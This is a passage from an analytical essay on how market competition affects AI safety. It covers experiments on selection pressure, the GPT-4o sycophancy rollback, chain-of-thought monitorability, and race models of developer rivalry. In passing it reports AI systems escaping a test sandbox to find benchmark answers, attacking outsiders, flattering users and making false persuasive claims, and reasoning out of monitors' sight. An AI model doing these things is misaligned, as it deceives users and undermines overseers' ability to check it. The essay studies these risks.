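| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training had added 57 points to K3's score, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. The released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. DeepSeek's model also limits what the cuts could achieve, since a criminal who wanted a stronger open-weight model for hacking could use it instead.

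The cuts do not appear to have hurt Moonshot much. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to the leading closed models. In December it still ranked first among open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Neither result measures the effect of the cuts, because Moonshot published results with and without them for hacking but not for ordinary coding. If few paying customers want a model that can break into other people's computers, Moonshot can protect outsiders by removing some of that ability without losing many sales, and the case is weak evidence of what it would do if safety meant losing more.

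Moonshot says that it doesn't want open weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. It also had other reasons to be careful. The White House had accused the company in July of using banned chips, and K3 had attracted scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), following a Reuters report, says that China had proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI a week before the release. A company in that position might make the same cuts to satisfy both governments.

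In the same release that limited one dangerous skill, Moonshot also made its model more autonomous. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertised stronger performance on long-horizon coding, with the score on Moonshot's own test rising from 55.95% to 61.2%. In one long run, the model worked through 167 "missions" to teach a simulated human body to walk.

### Fixed steps inside business agents

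Business-software companies have more reason to limit autonomy itself. In late 2025, Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, added a scripting language called Agent Script to its Agentforce product. A business can use it to specify steps that must always happen in a set order and leave the rest to the model. A refund script, for instance, might require the agent to confirm the buyer's identity and check the purchase date before it offers any money, but let the model decide how to word the conversation. Most of the business systems that Pan and colleagues studied in 2025 had a similar fixed sequence.

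Claude Code also has fixed limits. Users can write rules about what the agent may do, and these generally take effect before auto mode's classifier examines an action. The classifier is also meant never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address, and customers can add to that list. Choosing between workflows and agents is therefore partly a matter of deciding which steps to fix. A company that sells AI for handling refunds and insurance approvals will fix many of them, because a missed step costs its customers money and the correct order rarely changes. Debugging can't follow a fixed sequence like this.

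### Why do companies build agents?

The simplest explanation for all these agents is that customers want them, and investors are enthusiastic too, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out. But AI companies are also customers for their own products. The same page describes two OpenAI researchers who said in July 2025 that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself, and that they were working hard to automate their own jobs. At Anthropic, auto mode is the default for all internal use of Claude Code. It once stopped an agent there from shutting down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors, so agents evidently work with the systems that train new models.

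Founders may also build agents because they believe agents are the future. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that agents might join the workforce that year, and OpenAI released its agent Operator the same month. His forecast probably both expressed a sincere belief and helped to sell the product.

What would change AI companies' behaviour depends on why they build agents. If they build agents mainly for customers, anything that makes agents less attractive to buyers, such as higher insurance premiums, should lead them to build fewer. A company that mainly wants faster research would keep building agents for its own use even if it could not sell any.

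All three motives would lead to the same product launches, so the launches can't be used to tell the motives apart. Better evidence would come from companies that sell agents but do no frontier research. If business-software companies give their agents as much freedom as OpenAI and Anthropic do, customer demand is probably enough to explain it. If they keep their agents to scripted steps for similar tasks, something besides demand may be driving OpenAI and Anthropic.

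Many businesses want agents that process invoices, but very few need one that can design experiments on new ways to train AI. A company that spent heavily on the second kind would probably be doing it for its own research. The same is probably true of a company that kept scarce computing power for its own agents while paying customers waited.

Belief in agents is the hardest motive to identify, because founders who hold it will also expect agents to sell well and speed up research. The best evidence would come from a company that kept building agents for years even though they sold poorly and did little for its own researchers, and that stopped only when its leadership changed. Belief would then be the most likely explanation.

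Companies could measure customer demand directly by offering the same model in two versions, one that proposes each action and one that carries it out. They would randomly assign customers to a version and offer it at several prices. The difference in what customers paid would show how much they value the autonomy, separately from the quality of the model. Companies could then repeat the offer, clearly stating each version's error rate, to learn how much customers still value the autonomy once they know the risks to themselves.

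## How selecting for one trait changes others

Buyers who choose a product for one quality also get whatever comes with it. Farmers who bred chickens to grow faster, for example, also got birds with weaker legs. Biologists call such traits correlated, meaning that selecting for one also changes the other, even if nobody wanted the second change. Buyers don't pay for many of the traits that make an AI system safe. If such a trait is correlated with something they do pay for, competition will still change it, which could make the system safer or more dangerous.

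### A market in arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that produced this effect. Each run began with 20 AI systems, which the paper calls agents, though they only answered arithmetic questions such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each question.

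Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer but could write as much as they liked. In the other, they paid one unit for each token they wrote, with no penalty for errors. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation of that survivor's instructions for the new agent. They ran each market ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

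Most of the original agents could not survive for long. In the market that fined errors, an agent that is right with probability a earns on average

100 − 500(1 − a)

per round, which is positive only if a is above 80%. The first agents were right 37% of the time, so they lost about 215 units per round. In the other market, an agent made money only if it wrote fewer than 100 tokens per answer, and the first agents wrote about 309. In either market, a typical starting agent would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

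| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged for | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments (neutral) | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging for tokens made accuracy collapse, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. The model needed intermediate steps to multiply five-digit numbers, and because the researchers had switched off its separate thinking mode, it had to write those steps in its answer. Instructions that suppressed the steps saved money and spread. By the last rounds they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while agents in the other market had instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the number of tokens was 0.82, so differences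 in length can account statistically for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy.

In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, selection was so severe that every agent in the final population descended from the same one of the original 20. Selection was also unfinished when the runs ended. The average agent still wrote 160 tokens in the last round and so lost 60 units on each answer, and with more rounds the answers might have become shorter still.

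None of the agents could have planned this, because they did not know the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. Every agent ran on the same model throughout, and only the mix of instructions changed. A company that tested each agent separately for bad intentions would have found nothing wrong.

### Selection or drift?

The rewriting alone could have changed the agents, even without market pressure. If Claude tends to make instructions longer and more careful when asked to vary them, accuracy will rise under any payment rule. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore ran a neutral condition without money. Each round, they removed two randomly chosen agents and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents.

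Accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that rise could be due to chance, but it suggests that the rewriting favoured careful instructions. If so, the collapse in the market that charged for tokens is stronger evidence, because selection had to overcome a drift towards accuracy. The other market's success is less impressive, because its final accuracy was only 27 points above the neutral condition's. Its agents also wrote more than the neutral ones, 443 tokens against 383, but that difference could be chance. The experiment therefore shows that charging for tokens can ruin accuracy, but not that rewarding accuracy makes agents write more.

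### What a real buyer would change

In the experiment, no customer left because of wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that a real buyer who found nine in ten sums wrong would stop paying. They expect this kind of decline mainly where nobody can check the work or nobody bothers to.

Neither market put a price on both traits, but the results allow a rough estimate of what would happen if one did. Compare an agent like those at the end of the first market (94% accuracy, 443 tokens) with one like those at the end of the second (10%, 160 tokens). The careful agent writes 283 more tokens and makes 0.84 fewer errors per answer. If each token costs c and each error costs the buyer L, the careful agent is the better choice when

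0.84·L > 283·c

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens, so the extra working costs 1.1 cents and is worth buying if an error costs the buyer more than about 1.3 cents. If each error costs a dollar, even a buyer who notices only one error in fifty has reason to choose the careful agent. Competition would produce silent, inaccurate agents for work like this only if buyers noticed almost no errors or if the errors hurt someone else.

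The correlation also depends on what companies can vary. In this experiment, only the instructions could change. A company outside the experiment could give its agents a calculator, and they would answer correctly in a few tokens. A better design can separate many correlated traits, but someone has to notice the problem and have a reason to pay for the solution.

Selection can also improve a trait that buyers would want. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents decided how much to give to one another. In each of ten generations, the most successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and earned more. Agents built on Gemini 1.5 did not reliably do so, and those built on GPT-4o became less cooperative. The experiment had no neutral condition, so drift may explain some of the changes.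 Still, different models changed in different directions under the same rules, so a market's rules are not enough to predict what else will change.

### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

Selection can also act on the model itself during training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each chose between two messages.

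El and Zou trained models on these choices in two ways. In one, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member would think of the messages. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims and other harms. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful throughout.

The results for text feedback show how success and false claims changed in the same model.

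| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before | Messages with false claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

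The paper's summary presents this more dramatically, pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The 6.3% means that one version of Llama won 56.3% of its contests, compared with the 50% expected between equal models. There were no actual purchases. The 14.0% comes from a different version, trained by the other method. The rises in harm are relative to low starting rates. For Llama's sales pitches, 14.0% is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's social media posts are the most worrying case, with about 31 more false posts per thousand.

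The direction of the effect is more consistent than its size. El and Zou also counted populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Harm increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version. In the other two, false claims in Llama's social media posts became less common.

Some of the harm may come from the training procedure rather than the audience's choices. After training, Qwen's sales pitches won hardly any more contests, but the share with false claims rose by more than a third. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. A neutral condition like Pilgrim and colleagues' would have required training another copy on messages picked at random.

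Shown pairs of Llama's product descriptions, people also preferred the trained model's version, choosing it in 520 of 925 cases (56%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This doesn't prove that the false claims attracted them, but the set-up did nothing to discourage such claims, since the simulated customers saw only the pitches. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product listing did not mention silicone. A real customer might return the case and leave a bad review. The experiment is therefore a better guide to claims that customers cannot check, such as a promise that a product will last for ten years.

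### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A similar thing happened to ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. They can rate each reply thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI uses these ratings when it trains its models. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

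*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's first explanation on its user forum, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. As a result, the model gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous" (quoted in Willison, 2025). People often enjoy agreement when they rate a reply, so a model that learns to earn approval will also learn to agree with users who are wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general pattern as models exploiting quirks in the people who judge their answers instead of improving the answers.

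The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and the episode was not a controlled experiment. The selection also happened in training, not through customers leaving for a rival. But the episode shows that the mechanism can affect a finished product despite a large company's checks.

The speed of the withdrawal is some evidence that public criticism can correct a mistake like this. Willison had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. But the criticism worked because the flattery was obvious, and a milder version might have raised the ratings without anyone complaining.

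OpenAI's remedy in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* was to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is a better target because people who act on bad advice often regret it later, but it still measures only the user's satisfaction. If a model encourages a man's anger at his neighbour, he may be satisfied with the reply for months, and the neighbour's view of it isn't measured.

### The two uses of visible reasoning

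The arithmetic market removed visible reasoning as well as accuracy. Visible reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, is the readable working that a model writes before it answers or acts. An agent that writes only a number leaves no working to check. Visible reasoning can make the answer more accurate, and it lets a person or another program see what the model is trying to do.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the second use as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Reading a model's reasoning can reveal an intention to misbehave, though it misses some cases. The paper recommends that developers consider how each design decision affects this kind of monitoring. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford pointed out to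 Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened.

Written reasoning adds expense and delay. At $40 per million tokens, 10,000 tokens of it cost 40 cents, and a model that writes, say, 100 tokens per second takes 100 seconds to produce them. Paying a person to read it all adds to the expense. The buyer gets the full benefit of a more accurate answer but only part of the benefit of a model that people can check, since some of the attacks or accidents that checking prevents would have hurt outsiders. So buyers may pay for visible reasoning mainly because it improves answers, and it also protects outsiders, who pay nothing for it.

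That arrangement lasts only while models need to write to think well. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and in particular that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without written working. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve far harder mathematics problems without written working than any earlier model could.

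A model that can solve problems without writing out its reasoning may still write it out on most tasks. But people can no longer assume that the model had to reveal its plan to carry it out.

### Better prediction and silent reasoning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects this ability with pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next in a text, then

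perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity, meaning they are better at predicting the next token, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to the neural network have the same effect. Training by trial and error can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as developers make them more intelligent.

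Low perplexity and the ability to reason silently look like another pair of correlated traits. Developers lower perplexity because better prediction improves almost everything a model does, and silent reasoning improves along with it, even if no developer wants unreadable models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence for the same link and calls on all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

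Without such figures, buyers cannot choose a model that is easier to monitor even if they want one. The 2025 paper on monitorability recommended that developers measure and report how easily their models can be monitored. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) says that under a European code of practice, developers report this to the EU's AI Office. Those filings inform a regulator but may not help customers compare products.

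### Is commercial pressure the cause?

Nobody has shown that models are getting better at silent reasoning because customers dislike paying for words. AISI tracked what models can do, and Wang and colleagues studied which kinds of training and design produce the ability. Neither looked at why companies made those choices. A laboratory with no customers would also want a model that predicts better. Competition for customers is surely one reason companies spend so much on better models, but that makes silent reasoning a by-product of the demand for capability.

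Recurrent depth is the best candidate for a technique adopted directly to cut costs. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported that OpenAI had used it in Astra. An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once, while a model with recurrent depth repeats some of the layers, so it can do more work between one written token and the next. Kahn explains that this can cut the computing needed for each request but leaves part of the reasoning unwritten. Kahn connects the saving to complaints from many businesses about the cost of the best models, but OpenAI has not given this as its reason for using the technique.

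OpenAI also disputes that the technique has made much difference. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company cares deeply about being able to read its models' reasoning, and other researchers there said it had limited the technique to keep that reasoning readable. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, published by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, Pachocki said the depth of computation in today's leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expects monitoring to get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", which fits the finding about perplexity. Several experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

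*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more benign explanation for Astra's shorter reasoning. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and rechecks its work less often, so it needs to write less. Within OpenAI's previous family of models, Luna needed 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to understand. This may well explain why Astra writes less, but it doesn't explain AISI's result, which concerns the problems a model can solve when it writes no working at all. Raschka also notes that OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra reports that its reasoning has become harder for people to monitor, though without evidence that recurrent depth is the cause.

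Companies sell speed. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises that the model completes computer tasks in about 47% less time than Sol, taking roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75, and succeeds more often. Customers who pay for that speed cannot tell how much of it comes from fewer mistakes, faster software or the model writing less.

The same page presents Astra as safer. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. But in AISI's simulated scenarios, Astra sometimes tried to attack outsiders. Good written reasoning would help investigators work out why the two tests of Astra gave such different results.

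To find out whether cost is the cause, outsiders would need to know how heavily, if at all, developers penalise long reasoning during training, and whether the penalty rises when customers complain about prices. Pricing offers another test, because shorter reasoning saves a seller money on fixed-fee subscriptions but lowers its revenue when it charges by the token. If the same model consistently wrote less for the same task in fixed-fee products than in per-token ones, that would be evidence of commercial pressure.

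### Accuracy has paid for longer reasoning so far

So far, though, customers have bought models that write out long reasoning, despite their being expensive to run, because they give better answers. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki recalls the mid-2023 research that convinced OpenAI it could train such models on a large scale, and describes them three years later as a rapidly growing part of the economy. If buyers had cared mainly about the price per answer, these models would not have become widely used.

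Pilgrim and colleagues' correlation of 0.82 between length and accuracy supports this reply, since it held in all three conditions. But it comes from one model doing one kind of sum with its thinking mode off. Selecting for accuracy also favors good reasoning whether or not the model writes it down, so it no longer favors writing once a model can reason nearly as well without it.

Suppose that an error costs a buyer $5 and that 2,000 tokens of written reasoning cost 8 cents. If an older model is right 40% of the time without written reasoning and 90% of the time with it, the reasoning is worth $2.50 per answer to the buyer. If a newer model is right 97% of the time without it and 98% with it, the reasoning is worth only 5 cents, and the buyer saves money by turning it off. But if the reasoning also protected outsiders from 10 cents of expected harm per answer, its total benefit would be 15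 cents, which is still more than it costs. These figures are invented, but AISI's results suggest that the gap between accuracy with and without written reasoning is closing.

Harder tasks can make visible reasoning useful again. A model that solves today's problems without written reasoning may need pages of it for the problems customers bring next year, and customers have so far kept moving to longer tasks. Whether visible reasoning keeps its commercial value therefore depends on whether tasks get harder faster than models improve at solving them without it.

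Developers can also select for readable reasoning directly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe experiments on models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training that compressed it. They added a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

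H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains after they read the reasoning C. If a reader thinks an agent is equally likely to delete or keep a file, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning makes them 90% sure of one outcome, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the reasoning has provided 0.53 bits of information.

Bakker and Anwar's extra training made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three of the damaged models they tested, and it also helped in undamaged models. Because the method needs no monitor during training, it doesn't reward a model for reasoning that a monitor finds unsuspicious. That kind of reward might teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning instead of behaving well. A developer that wanted to keep its models readable could therefore use this training, although most of its customers would be unable to see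 the benefit.

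## How rivalry between developers affects spending on safety

A developer that trains its AI systems to keep their reasoning readable spends money on something most customers cannot see, while a rival may spend the same money on a faster or cheaper system. Theorists have modelled this kind of choice in two ways, with opposite results. In race models, developers gain a great deal by being first and can move faster by skipping precautions, so rivalry reduces safety. Product-quality models assume instead that safer systems cause fewer costly accidents, which leads competing firms to spend more on safety.

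### A race between two companies

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) and Han and colleagues (2020) each published a race model of AI development and argued that the advantage of moving first can make unsafe development attractive to each developer, even when it makes harm more likely. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned this idea into a game with definite payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

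Two players each run a company in a race. In every round, each player chooses Safe, which moves their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves it forward 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is further ahead when it ends wins 100 units of currency, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earn 1 unit each if both choose Safe, or 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

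The danger in Unsafe is a setback that can hit a player who wins or ties, wiping out everything that player has earned:

chance of a setback = p × (unsafe rounds / all rounds)

Here p is the maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, one player always chooses Unsafe and the other always chooses Safe. The unsafe player earns 9 × 2.4 = 21.6 units during the race and wins the 100-unit prize, for a total of 121.6. If p is 60%, that player has a 40% chance of keeping the money, so the expected payoff is 48.6 units. The same arithmetic gives the other results.

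| Maximum risk (p) | Both always safe | You unsafe, rival safe | Both always unsafe | You safe, rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, a player should do what it expects its rival to do. Even at 90%, a player facing an unsafe rival earns 6.8 by being unsafe and 5.4 by being safe. Both players can therefore end up unsafe, although each would have earned 59 if both had been safe.

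A little cheating is more tempting than constant recklessness. A player who takes one unsafe round in nine beats an always-safe rival by half a step. At the 90% level, that round carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player's expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe. But if the player cheats in the first round and the rival does the same in the second, the race ends in a tie and the first cheater's expected payoff drops to 54. Careful players can therefore protect themselves by copying a rival's cheating, if they see it in time to respond.

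### What people did in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online. Of these, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis included 338. The prize was worth £2. Players could see their rival's previous choice, both companies' progress and the risk each had built up.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time at the 10% risk level and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. At the highest level, a winner who chose Unsafe that often had roughly an even chance of losing everything. The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60% and that people's attitudes to risk would affect how often they chose it, but the results supported neither.

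The difference between the 10% risk level and the higher levels is larger than chance would easily produce, but the groups also differed in nationality. The researchers added the 10% condition later, and 69% of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23% at the 60% level and 43% at the 90% level. After adjusting for nationality and other player characteristics, they found no clear effect of risk level.

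The finding in the paper's title, that people took more risks when they fell behind, comes from an analysis the researchers devised after seeing these results. When both players had just chosen Safe, someone a full step ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe. The estimated effect would lower a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. But chance alone would produce an effect at least this large almost 5% of the time in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and about 11% of the time in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Winners also chose Unsafe more than losers did, partly because choosing Unsafe helps a player win.

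The stronger finding is that players tended to follow their rivals. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player who otherwise had an even chance of choosing it became about 65% likely to do so. But this result was also only borderline significant (p = 0.057) in the preregistered analysis. That analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, since two players may behave alike because of something earlier in their game, without either reacting to the other's last move.

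More importantly, every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results don't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. Players developing the same technology alone might have chosen Unsafe just as often, because it pays more per round. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas a real developer's accident can harm people outside the company.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. With strong selection, the most successful strategy at 10% was to always be unsafe. At 60% it was to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start safe and then copy the rival. Higher stakes for the player can therefore make caution spread, but players who use the winning cautious strategy still become unsafe when their rival does.

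### When safety lowers a firm's costs

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, starts from a different kind of business. Several travel agencies, for example, use a chatbot that runs on the same company's language model. The chatbot saves staff time, but sometimes it gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or brings a fine. Training on more safety data makes these accidents rarer. In Tsoy's model, each sale costs the agency

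a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety data. The term a is what a sale would cost with perfect training, b sets how much the agency loses to accidents when it has little data, and β sets how quickly more data reduces them. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the cost of accidents.

If the model's maker collects N examples and the agency collects k of its own, then n = k + N^ρ, where ρ is less than 1 because general data suit a particular business less well. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the maker's examples are as useful as 100 of the agency's own.

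The agency adds data until the next example costs more than it saves. If each example costs λ, and the agency loses A dollars of profit for every extra dollar a sale costs, the best amount of data is

n = (β·b·A/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Suppose β is 1, b is $4, λ is $1 and A is 10,000. The agency wants n to be 200, which reduces the cost of accidents to 2 cents per sale. If the maker's data already count as 100, the agency collects another 100. The agency collects less when the maker contributes more, but the total never falls.

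Competition enters through A. An agency with lower costs can sell more, and some of the new customers come from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, but the agencies together gain nothing when a customer moves from one to another. So each agency has more to gain from safety data than the industry as a whole does. With m competing firms whose products are substitutes to a degree γ, between 0 and 1, the ratio is

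A for one firm / A for the industry = (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

For six agencies with γ at 0.75, the ratio is 4. The industry's A is then 2,500, and the amount of data that maximises joint profit is 100, half of what each agency chooses. Tsoy also calculates the amount that maximises firms' profits plus customers' gains from their purchases, which is about 184 in this example. The competing agencies each choose more than that, but this measure excludes the harm that accidents do to customers, so the agencies may still be spending too little when that harm is included.

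More rivals do not always mean more safety. Tsoy compares competing firms with firms that coordinate to maximise profit, and having more competitors also leaves each firm with smaller sales over which to spread the cost of data. In the same example with two agencies instead of six, each would want n to be about 264 rather than 200. With enough customers, the model's maker may find it worth doing so much safety training that the agencies do none.

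The maker may still do less safety work than everyone would want, because the work benefits every agency and the maker recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Suppose a round of safety training costs the maker $400 and saves each of six agencies $100, or $600 in total. If the maker can bargain for only half of each agency's gain, it earns $300 and does not do the training. The agencies could all profit by paying more, but each negotiates separately. In Tsoy's model, charging by the token makes this worse than charging a flat fee, because it raises the cost of every sale, so agencies sell less and use the AI less.

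These results apply to frequent, limited errors such as bad advice. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes. A firm can learn how often its chatbot misleads customers and what each complaint costs, but it has no data on an accident that has never happened and might bankrupt it. The model also includes only the costs that fall on the firm.

### Why the models disagree

The models' results differ because their assumptions differ about what a developer loses by being careful. Tsoy assumes that safety data cost money but never make an AI less useful, since a developer can mix in ordinary training data to preserve its other skills. Tsoy's model also has no race to launch, and the savings from AI are too small for any firm to drive the others out. In the race game, by contrast, a careful company moves at two-thirds of the speed of a careless one, and the prize goes to whichever company is ahead.

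Removing the speed difference from the race game reverses its result. If Safe and Unsafe both moved a company one step, and the payments in each round stayed the same, every race would end in a tie. At the 60% level, a company facing a safe rival would earn 59 by choosing Safe and 28.6 by choosing Unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it would earn 55.4 by choosing Safe and 27.2 by choosing Unsafe. Safe would be the better choice whatever the rival did, at both 60% and 90%. Splitting the prize equally regardless of who was ahead would have the same effect. The original result therefore requires both that caution slows a company down and that finishing behind reduces its share of the prize.

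Adding a cost of delay to Tsoy's formula has the opposite effect. Suppose that each extra example also holds up the agency's launch and loses it d dollars of business to rivals. With β at 1, the best amount of data becomes

n = √(b·A/(λ + d))

When d is zero, n is 200, as before. If d rises to $3 and nothing else about the firm changes, n falls to 100. If d rises to $99, n falls to 20, which raises the cost of accidents from 2 cents per sale to 20 cents.

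Both assumptions hold for some safety work. A travel agency can improve its chatbot's advice while the old version stays in use, and no rival will capture the whole market in the meantime. Protecting outsiders from misuse more often makes a product less useful, as when Anthropic's safeguards made Fable 5.1 worse at ordinary coding. Work that must finish before a new model can be trained or released causes delays, which matter most to the companies building the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that markets reward well-controlled systems is therefore more plausible for firms that use AI models than for companies competing to build the next one.

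### Promises that depend on rivals

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Most measures of this kind are voluntary, so a company that falls behind its rivals can rewrite them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce the adjustment.

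Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME magazine that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead. The new policy still provided for a delay if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

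Fudan University has published a summary of a report that makes the same case in general terms: a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its safety goals. Race models predict this sort of revision, and OpenAI's clause has the same form as the strategy that succeeds at the 90% level, which is to start safe and then copy the rival. But a company that wanted looser rules because the old ones were expensive could also cite competition, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

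A conditional promise works less well outside the game. In the experiment, each player saw the other's choice immediately, but a developer might not learn for months that a rival has skipped a safety test, or might wrongly believe that it has. If both companies promise to be as careful as the other, a false rumour could lead both to cut back on safety.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

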